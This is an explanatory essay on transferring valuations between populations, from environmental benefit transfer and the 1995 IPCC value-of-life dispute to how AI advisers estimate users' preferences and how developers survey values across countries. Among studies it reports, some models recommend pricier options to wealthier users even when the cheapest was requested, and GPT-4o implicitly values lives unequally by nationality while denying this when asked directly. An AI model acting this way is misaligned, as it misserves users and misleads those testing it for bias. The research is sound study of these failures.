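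Information about the user also had exaggerated effects. Human business travellers valued club access about 25 per cent more than leisure travellers did. GPT-4o valued it at HK$12,730 for a business traveller and HK$160 for a student, or about 80 times as much for the business traveller. A large difference was reasonable because the descriptions were extreme: the business traveller's company would pay for everything, and the student wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. But the value of club access was also multiplied by 6 to 10 when the only information about the user was three earlier choices of the more expensive room.

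Another way to check an adviser is to ask for the same value in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $400 for flight A and $340 for flight B, and the tickets cost $350 and $300. The user would gain $50 from A and $40 from B, so B would have to be $10 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model is then asked directly how much B's price would have to change to make the two flights equally attractive, it should answer with a cut of about $10.

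In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran this check on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Depending on the model, the two answers differed by more than chance in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, and clearly favoured different options in 2 to 13 per cent. Even the best-fitting set of values differed from the models' answers by an average of 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotel rooms. People are inconsistent too, but Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions.

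### Valuing a longer life

Models did better on a question that seems harder. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories, with income, age at death and other details varied at random, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. The survey results were not yet public, so the model could not have learned them from its training text.

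A regression on the choices estimates how much weight each detail carried. Dividing the weight on length of life by the weight on income gives the value of a longer life in terms of income. If living 1 per cent longer changed people's choices as much as earning 3 per cent more, the value would be 3. When GPT-5.4 answered at once, it valued a longer life 44 per cent more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32 per cent less, but neither difference was statistically significant. When it reasoned first, it valued a longer life 126 per cent more than people did and avoiding hardship 75 per cent more.

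The errors without reasoning are close to an ordinary transfer error and far below those in the water referendum, possibly because the model had to choose between two lives and could not approve of both. In a referendum, a model that tends to approve of environmental plans will vote Yes to one tax after another. The people being predicted were also Americans, who feature heavily in models' training data, so the study doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could predict Ethiopians' choices as accurately.

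The results also show how well an adviser could predict a person's preferences from the average. People shown the same pair again four weeks later chose the same life 74 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.49. If people answer at random with probability ν and otherwise follow a settled preference, this correlation equals (1 − ν)², so ν is about 30 per cent. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, without this noise, an average of 80 per cent of people would prefer the same life in each pair.

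An adviser who always knew the majority's preference would therefore match 71 per cent of individual answers, and one who always knew the person's own preference would match 85 per cent. GPT-5.4 matched 66 to 68 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for another randomly chosen person. The model was near the limit for an adviser who knows only the majority's preference, so most of the remaining improvement would have to come from knowing the individual.

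### Starting from the average and asking the user

Unlike an environment agency, an adviser can try to get that knowledge by asking. The average then becomes a starting point that the user's answers correct. The standard statistical formula for combining the two is

estimate = w × user's answer + (1 − w) × population average

w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's true values, and τ is the standard deviation of the error in a user's answer. If people value a cleaner river at £30 on average, and σ and τ are both £20, then w is 0.5. The best estimate for a user who answers £60 is then £45.

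The formula also shows how much of a transfer error remains. If the £30 came from another country and is £10 too high, the estimate is £5 too high. After four answers with independent errors, w rises to 0.8 and £2 of the error remains. But if the user makes the same mistake every time, more questions won't correct it.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of getting this information. In the experiment, 267 Americans each made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted 13 new choices by each person.

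| What the model knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The model predicted nearly two thirds of the choices without any information about the person, and asking the person improved its accuracy. Two earlier choices were enough to predict as accurately as the person's written instructions, provided they were not the easiest ones. The written instructions fell short mainly because of how people described their preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, accuracy rose to 73 per cent. Instructions still worked better than choices for 28 per cent of people, but participants were not significantly better than chance at picking the method that suited them.

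Background information about a person seems to help less than evidence of their past choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk and long life. This changed the model's choices but did not improve its predictions overall. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that rich information about individuals made models only modestly more accurate. None of the models in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) predicted a particular person's answers better than the frequencies of other people's answers did.

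Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, found the same weakness in predicting sums of money. They gave three older models 65 facts about each of 522 Koreans and asked what each person would pay for a concert and an art exhibition. The predictions were correct 4 to 22 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to between 16 and 34 per cent when the models were also given the person's real answers to the preceding questions, though one of those answers already showed whether the person would go at all.

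### When users don't know what they want

Asking users what they prefer works only if they have an answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine buying a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants could state a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation.

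Saracay and colleagues then tested five models on simulated shoppers who had to learn about features in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 per cent of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but after five rounds of conversation, shoppers ended up with the right item only 28 per cent of the time. No model exceeded 56 per cent for any type of product. The models asked many questions but taught the shoppers too little. Valuation researchers describe the good to respondents before asking them to value it, and an adviser would have to do the same for a user who has never thought about river quality.

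Users also differ in how well they explain their situation. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) tested this by simulating people who followed a model's advice over their working lives. The simulated people accumulated less wealth when the questions to the model came from people with low financial literacy. An adviser that relies on what users write may therefore give the worst advice to those who most need it.

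### What advisers do with a user's income

Income is an obvious thing to ask about, but advisers can misuse it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same requests from 32 invented users who differed in wealth, health and other circumstances. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for health insurance. Some models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users even when they had to infer wealth from emails about other matters.

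A price gap can be reasonable, since richer people often do pay more for comfort, and Priyanshu and colleagues had no real customers to compare with. The gap is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20.

When users stated a maximum price, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit excluded about three quarters of the options, so the gap was bound to shrink. But a user who states a limit also tells the adviser the most they are willing to pay, so the adviser no longer has to guess it from their income.

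## Whether values should be adjusted by population

Richer users may object to an adviser that recommends more expensive flights to them, even if it is right about what they would pay. Surveys can in principle show what a population values, but whether a decision should follow those values also depends on who pays, who benefits and what people owe one another.

Economists have argued for decades about whether to adjust the value of a statistical life (VSL) for a population's income. The case for adjusting it is that it then reflects what people would themselves give up to reduce their risk of death. A government that used the VSL of a country with ten times the income could make its people spend $700 on a small cut in risk that they would pay only $70 for. Most of them would rather spend the money on food or school fees.

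The objection to adjusting values by population arises when someone adds up a policy's benefits across a richer and a poorer country. One death in the richer country can then count as much as ten in the poorer one, and a policy chosen on that basis will tend to protect people in the richer country first.

### The 1995 IPCC report

In 1995 this objection nearly stopped the second assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. A team of economists led by David Pearce of University College London had estimated the cost of global warming, including the deaths it would cause. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that they valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones.

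India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had complained about the method in a March letter to other environment ministers, reproduced in the Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995). He called it "absurd and discriminatory" and rejected the idea that the value of a life should be proportional to the victim's income. He also objected that converting losses into dollars at market exchange rates understated the damage to developing countries, which had not caused climate change.

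At a meeting in Geneva in late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the economists' chapter. According to the Indian magazine Down To Earth, the economists included R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute, so the dispute did not divide people neatly by nationality.

David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. "The report simply says that people value risks differently," he told Times Higher Education, adding that their incomes affect how they value them. He argued that valuing everyone equally would end with "allocating all our national income to life-saving". That argument has some force for a poor country, where safety measures costing less than $1.5 million per death avoided could easily add up to more than the country could afford. It is weaker for the richest countries, where the economists already used that figure.

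Much depends on the level at which lives are given equal value. Suppose warming causes 100 deaths, 10 in a country with a VSL of $1.5 million and 90 in a country with a VSL of $100,000.

| Value given to each death | Total damage | Poorer country's share |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's own VSL | $24 million | 38% |
| The average, $240,000, everywhere | $24 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $150 million | 90% |

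Using the average leaves the total unchanged, which fits David Pearce's remark that averaging would barely affect the study's overall conclusions. But it changes who appears to suffer most of the damage. Using the rich country's value also makes the total six times as large, which could justify much more spending on cutting emissions.

The Geneva delegations preferred the higher value, and so did Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group. The economists had put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of gross world product, and Meyer feared that governments would decide prevention was not worth the cost. David Pearce denied that the chapter was a case for inaction.

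Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, also argued that the chapter had measured the wrong thing. In their view, willingness to pay suits a benefit that people might buy, but global warming is a harm that other people impose. Economists should therefore ask what compensation the victims would accept, an amount that their income does not limit. On this view, asking poor people what they would pay to avoid the harm assumes they have no right to be free of it.

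Meyer and Cooper valued every life at $1.5 million and estimated the damage in 2050 at 12 to 130 per cent of gross world product. Only part of the increase comes from treating lives equally, because they also gave land the same value in every country, allowed for higher temperatures, and added deaths from malaria and malnutrition.

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, the text that governments finally approved, reports no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. It explains the effects of equalising values at the global average and at the rich countries' level, and recommends neither. The IPCC later took a firmer position. In the 2001 assessment, *Working Group III* described a single average VSL of about €1 million as a way to reflect the equal value of lives in global policy, and left national decisions to be treated separately. The IPCC (2007) described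 this approach as a recommendation intended to make studies treat all human beings as equal.

### The OECD's default and its exception

The most recent official advice, by contrast, is to use a different VSL for each country by default, scaled by income. *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 report on mortality risk, bases this advice on the strong correlation between willingness to pay for safety and GDP per head.

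The OECD allows an exception for formal groups of countries, such as the European Union, that assess common policies within a shared framework. Because each country in such a group typically has one vote, a single value of a statistical life (VSL) may be more appropriate. The OECD suggests that a single VSL could also be considered for policies on air pollution or climate change that affect several countries, although most climate studies still use values that differ by country.

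Anyone who chooses a single value must also decide how to average. The average VSL in the EU is $8.7 million if each country counts equally and $8.4 million if each person does. The choice matters little there, but a great deal for the world as a whole. The average VSL in the OECD's worldwide sample of studies is $5.5 million. Adjusting it to the average income of the world's population reduces it to $2.7 million, because most of the studies come from richer countries. The lower figure is about eleven times the $240,000 that the OECD's default method gives for Tanzania, and less than a third of the American value of $8.5 million.

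An average over studies gives more weight to populations that economists have surveyed more often. A reward model trained on pooled ratings has a similar flaw, since it gives the most weight to the countries that supplied the most ratings. A developer who wants one model for everyone could reweight the ratings by population, as the OECD did with incomes, but only for countries that have supplied ratings.

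### Equity weights

Equity weights are meant to treat people equally while keeping the measured values. The analyst multiplies each country's costs and benefits by a weight that is larger for poorer countries, on the grounds that an extra dollar matters more to a poorer person. The simplest weight is the world's average income divided by the country's average income. Using this weight assumes that a dollar matters ten times as much to a person with a tenth of the income.

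Suppose that VSL is proportional to income, so that it equals k × Yᵢ in every country, and that a policy prevents Dᵢ deaths in country i. The weighted benefit is

Σ (Ȳ / Yᵢ) × (k × Yᵢ) × Dᵢ = k × Ȳ × Σ Dᵢ

The countries' incomes cancel out, so every death counts for k × Ȳ, the VSL at the world's average income. The OECD's global figure of $2.7 million is an estimate of this quantity, although the OECD doesn't use equity weights. The IPCC noted in 2001 that using one average value for all countries amounts to weighting by income in this way.

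The result depends on VSL being exactly proportional to income. If e is the income elasticity of VSL and the weight is (Ȳ / Yᵢ)^η, where a higher η gives more weight to the poor, then a death counts in proportion to Yᵢ^(e − η). All deaths therefore count equally only if e equals η. If η is 1 but e is 1.5, a death in a country with a tenth of another's income counts about a third as much as a death in the richer country. If e is 0.5, it counts about three times as much.

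Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, three of the economists involved in the 1995 dispute, addressed this problem in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (1997). They accepted that weights could correct measured values if the distribution of income is unfair. They also found that equal values for everyone are compatible with a wide range of reasonable assumptions about welfare, but that under some assumptions no defensible view of welfare would support equal values.

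Equity weights also apply to costs, so it matters who pays. Take two countries with equal populations, incomes of $50,000 and $5,000, and VSLs of $7 million and $0.7 million. Their average income is $27,500, so the weights are 0.55 and 5.5. A programme could prevent one death in the poorer country for $1 million.

| Method | Who pays | Cost counts as | Benefit counts as | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
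| Own VSL, no weights | Either country | $1 million | $0.7 million | No |
| Richer country's VSL for all, no weights | Either country | $1 million | $7 million | Yes |
| Equity weights | Poorer country | $5.5 million | $3.85 million | No |
| Equity weights | Richer country | $0.55 million | $3.85 million | Yes |

With equity weights, the richer country should pay for the programme, but the poorer country should not spend its own money on something its people value at less than it costs. This meets the main concern on each side of the 1995 dispute. Methods without weights give the same result whichever country pays, so they either reject the programme even as a gift or recommend it even if the poorer country must fund it itself.

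Equity weights have not settled the matter. They imply an average value for every life, while Meyer and Cooper wanted every life valued at the rich countries' figure, partly because those countries had caused most of the damage. *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* points out a different problem for national governments, which is that the usual weights do not value domestic harm at the country's own figure. An American agency that used the OECD's global figure would value an American death at $2.7 million instead of $8.5 million. The paper offers four alternatives (sovereignty, altruism, good neighbour and compensation), which differ in how much a government cares about foreigners and how far it is liable for harming them.

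Weighted results are also easy to misread. In the example, a death counts as $3.85 million if the unit is a dollar to someone on the average income, $7 million if it is a dollar to someone in the richer country, and $0.7 million if it is a dollar to someone in the poorer country. *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* reports that this choice of unit makes estimates of the harm from carbon dioxide emissions differ by a factor of about 100. The choice does not matter if the analyst converts costs in the same way, but comparing a weighted benefit with an unweighted cost can give almost any answer. The OECD found no agreement on the rationale for equity weights or on how to apply them, and left them out of its recommendations.

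### What this means for an AI adviser

Whether an adviser should adjust to a user's income or country depends on what the user is asking. When users ask how much of their own money to spend on safety, it should adjust for income, because people can have equal worth and still be right to spend different amounts. If it recommended the same $400 safety device to rich and poor users on the grounds that every life is worth the same, some poor users would pay far more than the device is worth to them.

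The same adjustment would be wrong if a donor asked whether to prevent one death in the richer country or nine in the poorer one. Using each country's own VSL, the one death counts as $7 million and the nine as $6.3 million, so the adviser would choose the richer country. But the donor is paying, and what the people at risk could afford doesn't affect how much they need help. The adviser should count the deaths equally or use equity weights, either of which favors preventing the nine deaths.

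The argument for income-adjusted VSL does not support following a national majority's moral views, because it rests on what people would give up for their own benefit. Suppose 70 per cent of the people in a country think that a wife should obey her husband, and a woman there asks whether to take a job that her husband opposes. Following the majority's view may require her to give up a career, while the people who hold that view give up nothing. She may also be one of the 30 per cent who disagree with it.

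The majority's view may still help her predict how her family and employer will react, and an adviser that ignored it could get her into trouble. But the adviser can describe what most people around her think without using it as the standard for its advice.

### How GPT-4o traded lives between countries

Models can also have implicit values of their own for lives in different countries. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for them by giving models pairs of outcomes and asking which they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, half of them with the order reversed, and fitted a utility score to each outcome. For N lives in country X, they then fitted the curve

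U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another.

GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives and Chinese lives above American ones, the reverse of how these three countries rank by income. Mazeika and colleagues note that models deny ranking one group's lives above another's when asked directly. An adviser could therefore pass a bias test that relies on direct questions and still favour some countries when helping a charity choose between projects.

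The ratio of ten to one is hard to interpret, because it depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers as well as to nationality. If the slope a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

e^((b_Japan − b_US) / a)

Suppose the difference between the two b terms is 0.23. If a is 0.1, the model treats one Japanese life as equal to ten American lives. If a is 1, the same difference gives a ratio of only 1.26. A large ratio can therefore result from a strong preference for one nationality or from a weak response to the number of people involved. Some of the advisers in Alexander and Kling's referendum had a similar fault, in that they approved of clean water but hardly responded to the tax.

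GPT-4o's utilities were stable when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors or relabelled the options. But in all these checks the model had to choose one of two outcomes. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a neutral option in a similar test, it chose that option for every pair of countries. Its apparent preferences between nationalities may therefore reflect little more than how it breaks ties when it has to choose.

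That would be reassuring if the numbers of lives were equal. But an adviser that is neutral between saving ten people and saving one is not treating lives equally either, and a donor who can fund only one project needs an answer. A better test would vary the numbers, allow a neutral answer, and check whether the model is neutral only when the numbers match. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

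### Pluralist, universalist and procedural positions

People who disagree about adjusting models to countries often do so because they have different views of what makes a moral standard legitimate. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, take a pluralist view. They hold that conflicting values can each be legitimate, and that there is no single moral canon for a globally deployed AI to follow. Applying one tradition everywhere, whether American individualism or European human rights discourse, risks displacing the others.

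Their evidence comes from an early version of GPT-3, which they tested in 2021, before OpenAI had done much to align it. They asked it to summarise texts from different cultures. One summary presented Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty, and another turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control. These examples show that a model can replace a text's values with others common in its training data. But they come from a small set of texts and a model that no longer exists, so they are little evidence of how often current models do this.

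Johnson and colleagues agree with a common reply to pluralists, that the popularity of a view does not make it right. They use the World Values Survey to describe what people believe, not as moral guidance. They also say that some values are more coherent or inclusive than others, and that models should represent minorities. Their pluralism therefore supports making a model aware of many traditions, but gives little support to a model that adopts each country's majority view, which would impose one set of values per country instead of one for the world.

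Meyer and Cooper reject any difference in the value of life by nationality, race or gender, for both ethical and practical political reasons. An AI adviser following their principle could not count a Tanzanian's death for less than an American's when comparing aid projects, regardless of survey results.

Pluralists reply that standards described as universal usually come from a particular culture. Johnson and colleagues note that critics have accused even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of favouring Western liberal values. This is a good reason to be suspicious of long lists of universal values, but it is a weaker objection to this principle, because in 1995 an Indian minister demanded that lives count equally and a British economist defended valuing them differently.

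Johnson and colleagues also found that GPT-3 preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents better than those in other texts. They suggest that language negotiated by many countries may be harder to distort. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 was trained on many documents of this kind. Either way, a faithful summary does not make the values in it legitimate.

On a procedural view, legitimacy comes from how people reach a decision. The IPCC's 1995 summary distinguishes fair outcomes from fair procedures, which it says require that all parties can participate effectively in negotiations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that the people affected should negotiate an AI system's standards is also procedural. The Geneva meeting illustrates why procedure matters. According to Times Higher Education, the economists' chapter had passed scientific and governmental review, but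 the dispute came to a head only when government delegates had to approve its summary.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to correct the values they had found by training a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. They simulated the assembly with a language model, using citizen profiles drawn from the US census. Training raised the Llama model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They call this a proof of concept, since no real citizens took part.

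Even a real assembly of Americans would not solve the transfer problem, because users in Tanzania would be following standards that only Americans had discussed. A global assembly would have to decide how to allocate its seats. One seat per country would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while seats in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the total. Neither rule would protect a minority that is outvoted both in its own country and in the assembly.

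## When to transfer, when to adjust and when to survey again

No assembly or survey can cover every question in every country, so people sometimes have to borrow values from another population and decide whether they are good enough. Economists have developed a way to decide this for cost-benefit analysis, and much of it also works for language models.

### How analysts decide

The 2021 guidance by Johnston, Boyle and colleagues contains ten recommendations, which amount to roughly these steps:

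1. Define the value that the decision needs, including what changes, from what starting point, for whom and in what unit.
2. Search systematically for existing studies, including unpublished ones, and record why any were left out.
3. Choose a transfer method that suits the available data and the similarity of the places.
4. Convert everything to the same units, currency and year, and fill gaps from sources such as a census.
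5. Calculate the value per household and multiply it by the number of households affected.
6. Change the doubtful assumptions and see whether the decision changes.
7. Report every choice, so that others can repeat the work.

Analysts often have to return to earlier steps after reaching later ones. The guidance sets no threshold for how similar two places must be, and very strict matching may leave so few studies that one odd result dominates. The number of households counted in the fifth step often affects the total more than any other choice, even though the step looks trivial.

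Johnston, Boyle and colleagues advise against a transfer when the analyst lacks the information or resources to do it properly. But they warn against standards that are too strict, because officials who reject an imperfect estimate may end up treating the environmental benefit as zero.

### How much error a decision can bear

Some uses of a value require more accuracy than others. In the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's guide, Navrud ranks cost-benefit analysis as requiring the least, followed by national environmental accounts, pollution charges and finally compensation for damage, where a polluter pays the exact sum the analyst calculates. Boyle and colleagues note that when a transfer is used as evidence in a US court, the court's criteria for scientific evidence include a known error rate.

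In a cost-benefit analysis, the tolerable error depends on how far the value is from the cost. The median transfer error in the review by Kaul and colleagues was 39 per cent. Suppose an analyst transfers a value of £80 per household. If that is 39 per cent too high, the true value is about £58 (80 / 1.39), so a project costing £50 per household still passes, but one costing £60 is in doubt. If it is too low by the same percentage, the true value is about £131 (80 / 0.61), so the analyst can reject a project costing £140 with some confidence, but not one costing £100.

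Navrud recommends calculating the critical transfer error, the error at which the benefits only just cover the costs. With a transferred benefit estimate of £80, it is (80 − 50) / 50, or 60 per cent, for the project costing £50 and 33 per cent for the one costing £60. Analysts can then judge whether an error of that size is plausible for the places involved.

A project that passes the test at 39 per cent could still lose money, since half of the errors in the review were larger. The original survey may also be wrong. If it overstated willingness to pay by 35 per cent, the median error for such surveys, and the transfer added another 39 per cent, the true value would be about £43, and even the £50 project would lose money.

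A new survey is worth its cost only if it could prevent a large enough mistake. Suppose the analyst would approve the £60 project but sees a 20 per cent chance that it is worth only £45 per household. A perfect survey would then save £15 per household one time in five, or £3 on average. That comes to £30,000 in a town of 10,000 households, which may not pay for the survey, and £6 million in a country of two million households. Real surveys are imperfect, so they are worth somewhat less, but a developer with millions of users is closer to the second case.

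### Showing that two populations agree

Researchers often call a transfer valid when a statistical test finds no significant difference between the transferred and measured values. Kristofersson and Navrud (2005) argue in *Validity Tests of Benefit Transfer* that researchers should instead presume the values differ unless the data show otherwise. Economic theory gives no reason to expect equal values in different places, and small surveys often miss real differences.

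One proposal is to apply equivalence tests, which drug researchers use to check that two medicines have the same effect. The analyst first decides how large a gap between the two values would be acceptable, then tests whether the data rule out a larger one. In the simplest version, the values count as equivalent at the 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the acceptable range.

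In one example, a survey gives a value of $100 and a transfer gives $110. The tolerance is 20 per cent, the usual standard for medicines.

| Standard error of the gap | Usual test | 90% confidence interval for the gap | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Significant difference, transfer rejected | $3 to $17 | Equivalent |
| $8 | No significant difference, transfer accepted | −$3 to $23 | Equivalence not shown |

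A transfer passes the usual test only when the data are poor, but passing the equivalence test requires data good enough to show that the gap is small.

Kristofersson and Navrud also retested a Dutch study of meadowland that had reported a statistically valid transfer despite an error of 27 per cent. Even with a tolerance of 50 per cent, they could not show that the two values were equivalent. They conclude that the values must therefore be different, but the failed test does not establish a difference. One of the two samples had only 56 people, too few to settle the question either way.

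The simple test assumes that the estimates are normally distributed, but estimates of willingness to pay often aren't. *Benefit Transfer Equivalence Tests with Non-normal Distributions* (Johnston and Duke, 2008) extends the method to such cases. The tolerance is a harder problem, since the 20 per cent figure is a convention from another field. Kristofersson and Navrud think economists should set different tolerances for different uses.

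A developer could easily make the mistake that Kristofersson and Navrud describe. Suppose it asks 50 people in each of two countries which of two responses they prefer. The share preferring the first response could differ by 19 percentage points between the countries and still not be a statistically significant difference, so the developer might conclude that one model suits both.

Showing that two countries are within 5 points of each other takes far more respondents than estimating one country's share to within 5 points. About 385 people are enough for the estimate, because the 95 per cent margin of error on an evenly split question is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n). But with 385 people in each country, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap extends about 6 points either way, so even identical answers from the two samples would not show that the countries are within 5 points. If the true shares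 were equal, the developer would need about 1,700 people in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

### Which questions to ask in each country

Surveying 385 people in each of 100 countries would require 38,500 respondents, so a developer needs to choose where precision matters. Here too, the tolerable error depends on the decision. If the model gives everyone in a country the same response, the developer only needs to know which response the majority there prefers.

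Suppose countries' true shares follow a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The next table shows how often the majority in a new country would disagree with the average, and the avoidable loss averaged over all countries (the net share of users whom the local majority's choice would serve better).

| Average share preferring response A | Countries where most people prefer B | Average avoidable loss |
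|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 60% | 16% | 1.7 points |
| 52% | 42% | 6.1 points |

On the first question, the developer can transfer the answer and spend its money elsewhere. On the third, the average is a poor guide to which response suits a new country, and a local survey could improve the answers that many people get. A loss of 6.1 points amounts to about 61,000 people for every million who ask.

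The table doesn't account for how much is at stake. A developer might survey people about medical advice even if 75 per cent of people elsewhere agree, but transfer a preference about recipe length even if it divides people almost evenly.

### Combining a small local survey with data from elsewhere

A local survey doesn't have to replace the outside data. Navrud suggests surveying a small sample in the policy population and combining the result with earlier studies, although in 2007 he thought the method was not yet simple enough for routine use. For a share, the formula is

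estimate = w × local result + (1 − w) × outside average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true shares between countries, σ is the standard deviation of individual answers within a country, and n is the number of local respondents. The reasoning is the same as for combining a user's answer with a population average, but the letters mean different things. On an evenly split question, σ is 50 points. If τ is 10 points and n is 100, then σ²/n is 25 and w is 100 / 125, or 0.8. If 70 per cent of people elsewhere prefer response A but 50 per cent of the local sample do, the best estimate is 54 per cent.

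| Local respondents | Weight on local result | Typical error, local survey alone | Typical error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 10 points |
| 25 | 0.5 | 10 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 0.8 | 5 points | 4.5 points |
| 385 | 0.94 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

The outside data give as much information as σ²/τ² = 25 local interviews, so they help a great deal when the developer can reach only a few people and hardly at all when it can reach hundreds. The first 100 local interviews bring most of the gain in accuracy, cutting the typical error from 10 points to 4.5.

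The formula also shows when an adjustment is worth making. If a developer can predict part of the difference between countries, for example from incomes or older surveys, τ becomes the spread of the prediction errors. Halving τ to 5 points makes the outside data as informative as 100 interviews. An adjustment that increases the spread, as a poor prompt might, is worse than the plain average.

All this assumes that the local sample is representative. If the respondents come from a website whose users are richer and more secular than their compatriots, interviewing more of them will not remove the bias. Suppose the typical bias is b points, in either direction. The weight becomes

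w = τ² / (τ² + b² + σ²/n)

With 100 respondents, a bias of 10 points lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.44, and even with a million respondents the weight cannot exceed 0.5.

The calculation also covers only one question. A developer who asks 50 questions should expect two or three results to fall outside their 95 per cent margins by chance. The value of τ will also differ between questions, and an estimate of it must allow for sampling error. If surveys of 100 people in each country have a standard error of 5 points and their results have a standard deviation of 11.2 points, the true spread between countries is about 10 points, because 11.2² − 5² is about 100.

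Finally, the formula treats the new country as a random draw from the same distribution as the others. This lowers the average error but pulls estimates for unusual countries towards the average. If a country's true share is 30 points from the average, a combined estimate based on 25 local interviews will typically be 15 points too close to that average. A developer with reason to think a country is unusual should give the local answers more weight and interview more people there.

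Small surveys can also update old values. Navrud describes a test in which Zandersen and colleagues transferred a model of forest recreation in Denmark across 20 years. A fairly cheap household survey had shown that people were driving to forests less often, and updating the model with this information cut the transfer error by a factor of four, to 25 per cent. He also cites research in which values barely changed over one or two years but differed significantly after five. Public attitudes to AI may change faster than attitudes to forests, so a developer probably shouldn't rely on one round of ratings for long.

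### What developers and researchers have collected

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to collect values internationally. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the US, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four responses to each.

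OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with these rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, but did not check the final wording with participants. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's continuing investment in this kind of public feedback.

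The exercise can inform a single set of defaults for everyone, but it can't show what people in each country want. Outside the US, it had an average of about 37 participants per country. Even if all 37 had seen the same prompt, the margin of error would be 16 points. Agreement could therefore be much lower than 80 per cent in some countries.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper mostly by Meta researchers, used much larger samples in fewer places. Before building the Community Alignment dataset, the team had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples matched to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts. If the national samples were equal in size, about 1,000 people per country judged each prompt, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

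They also found that surveying more people cannot reveal a preference that none of the responses on offer reflects. For example, if a grieving user asks a model for comfort and every response is secular, raters who would like it to mention their faith cannot express that preference. When 21 models each wrote four responses in the usual way, at least one response reflected traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking for four responses that represented diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

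The variety of the responses also affected what models could learn. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on the choices of an AI judge, which picked the responses that best matched a given set of values. With the original responses from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, the trained models were hardly better than before at expressing those values. With deliberately varied responses, their answers beat the original model's about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used varied responses for Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, about two thirds of them in languages other than English.

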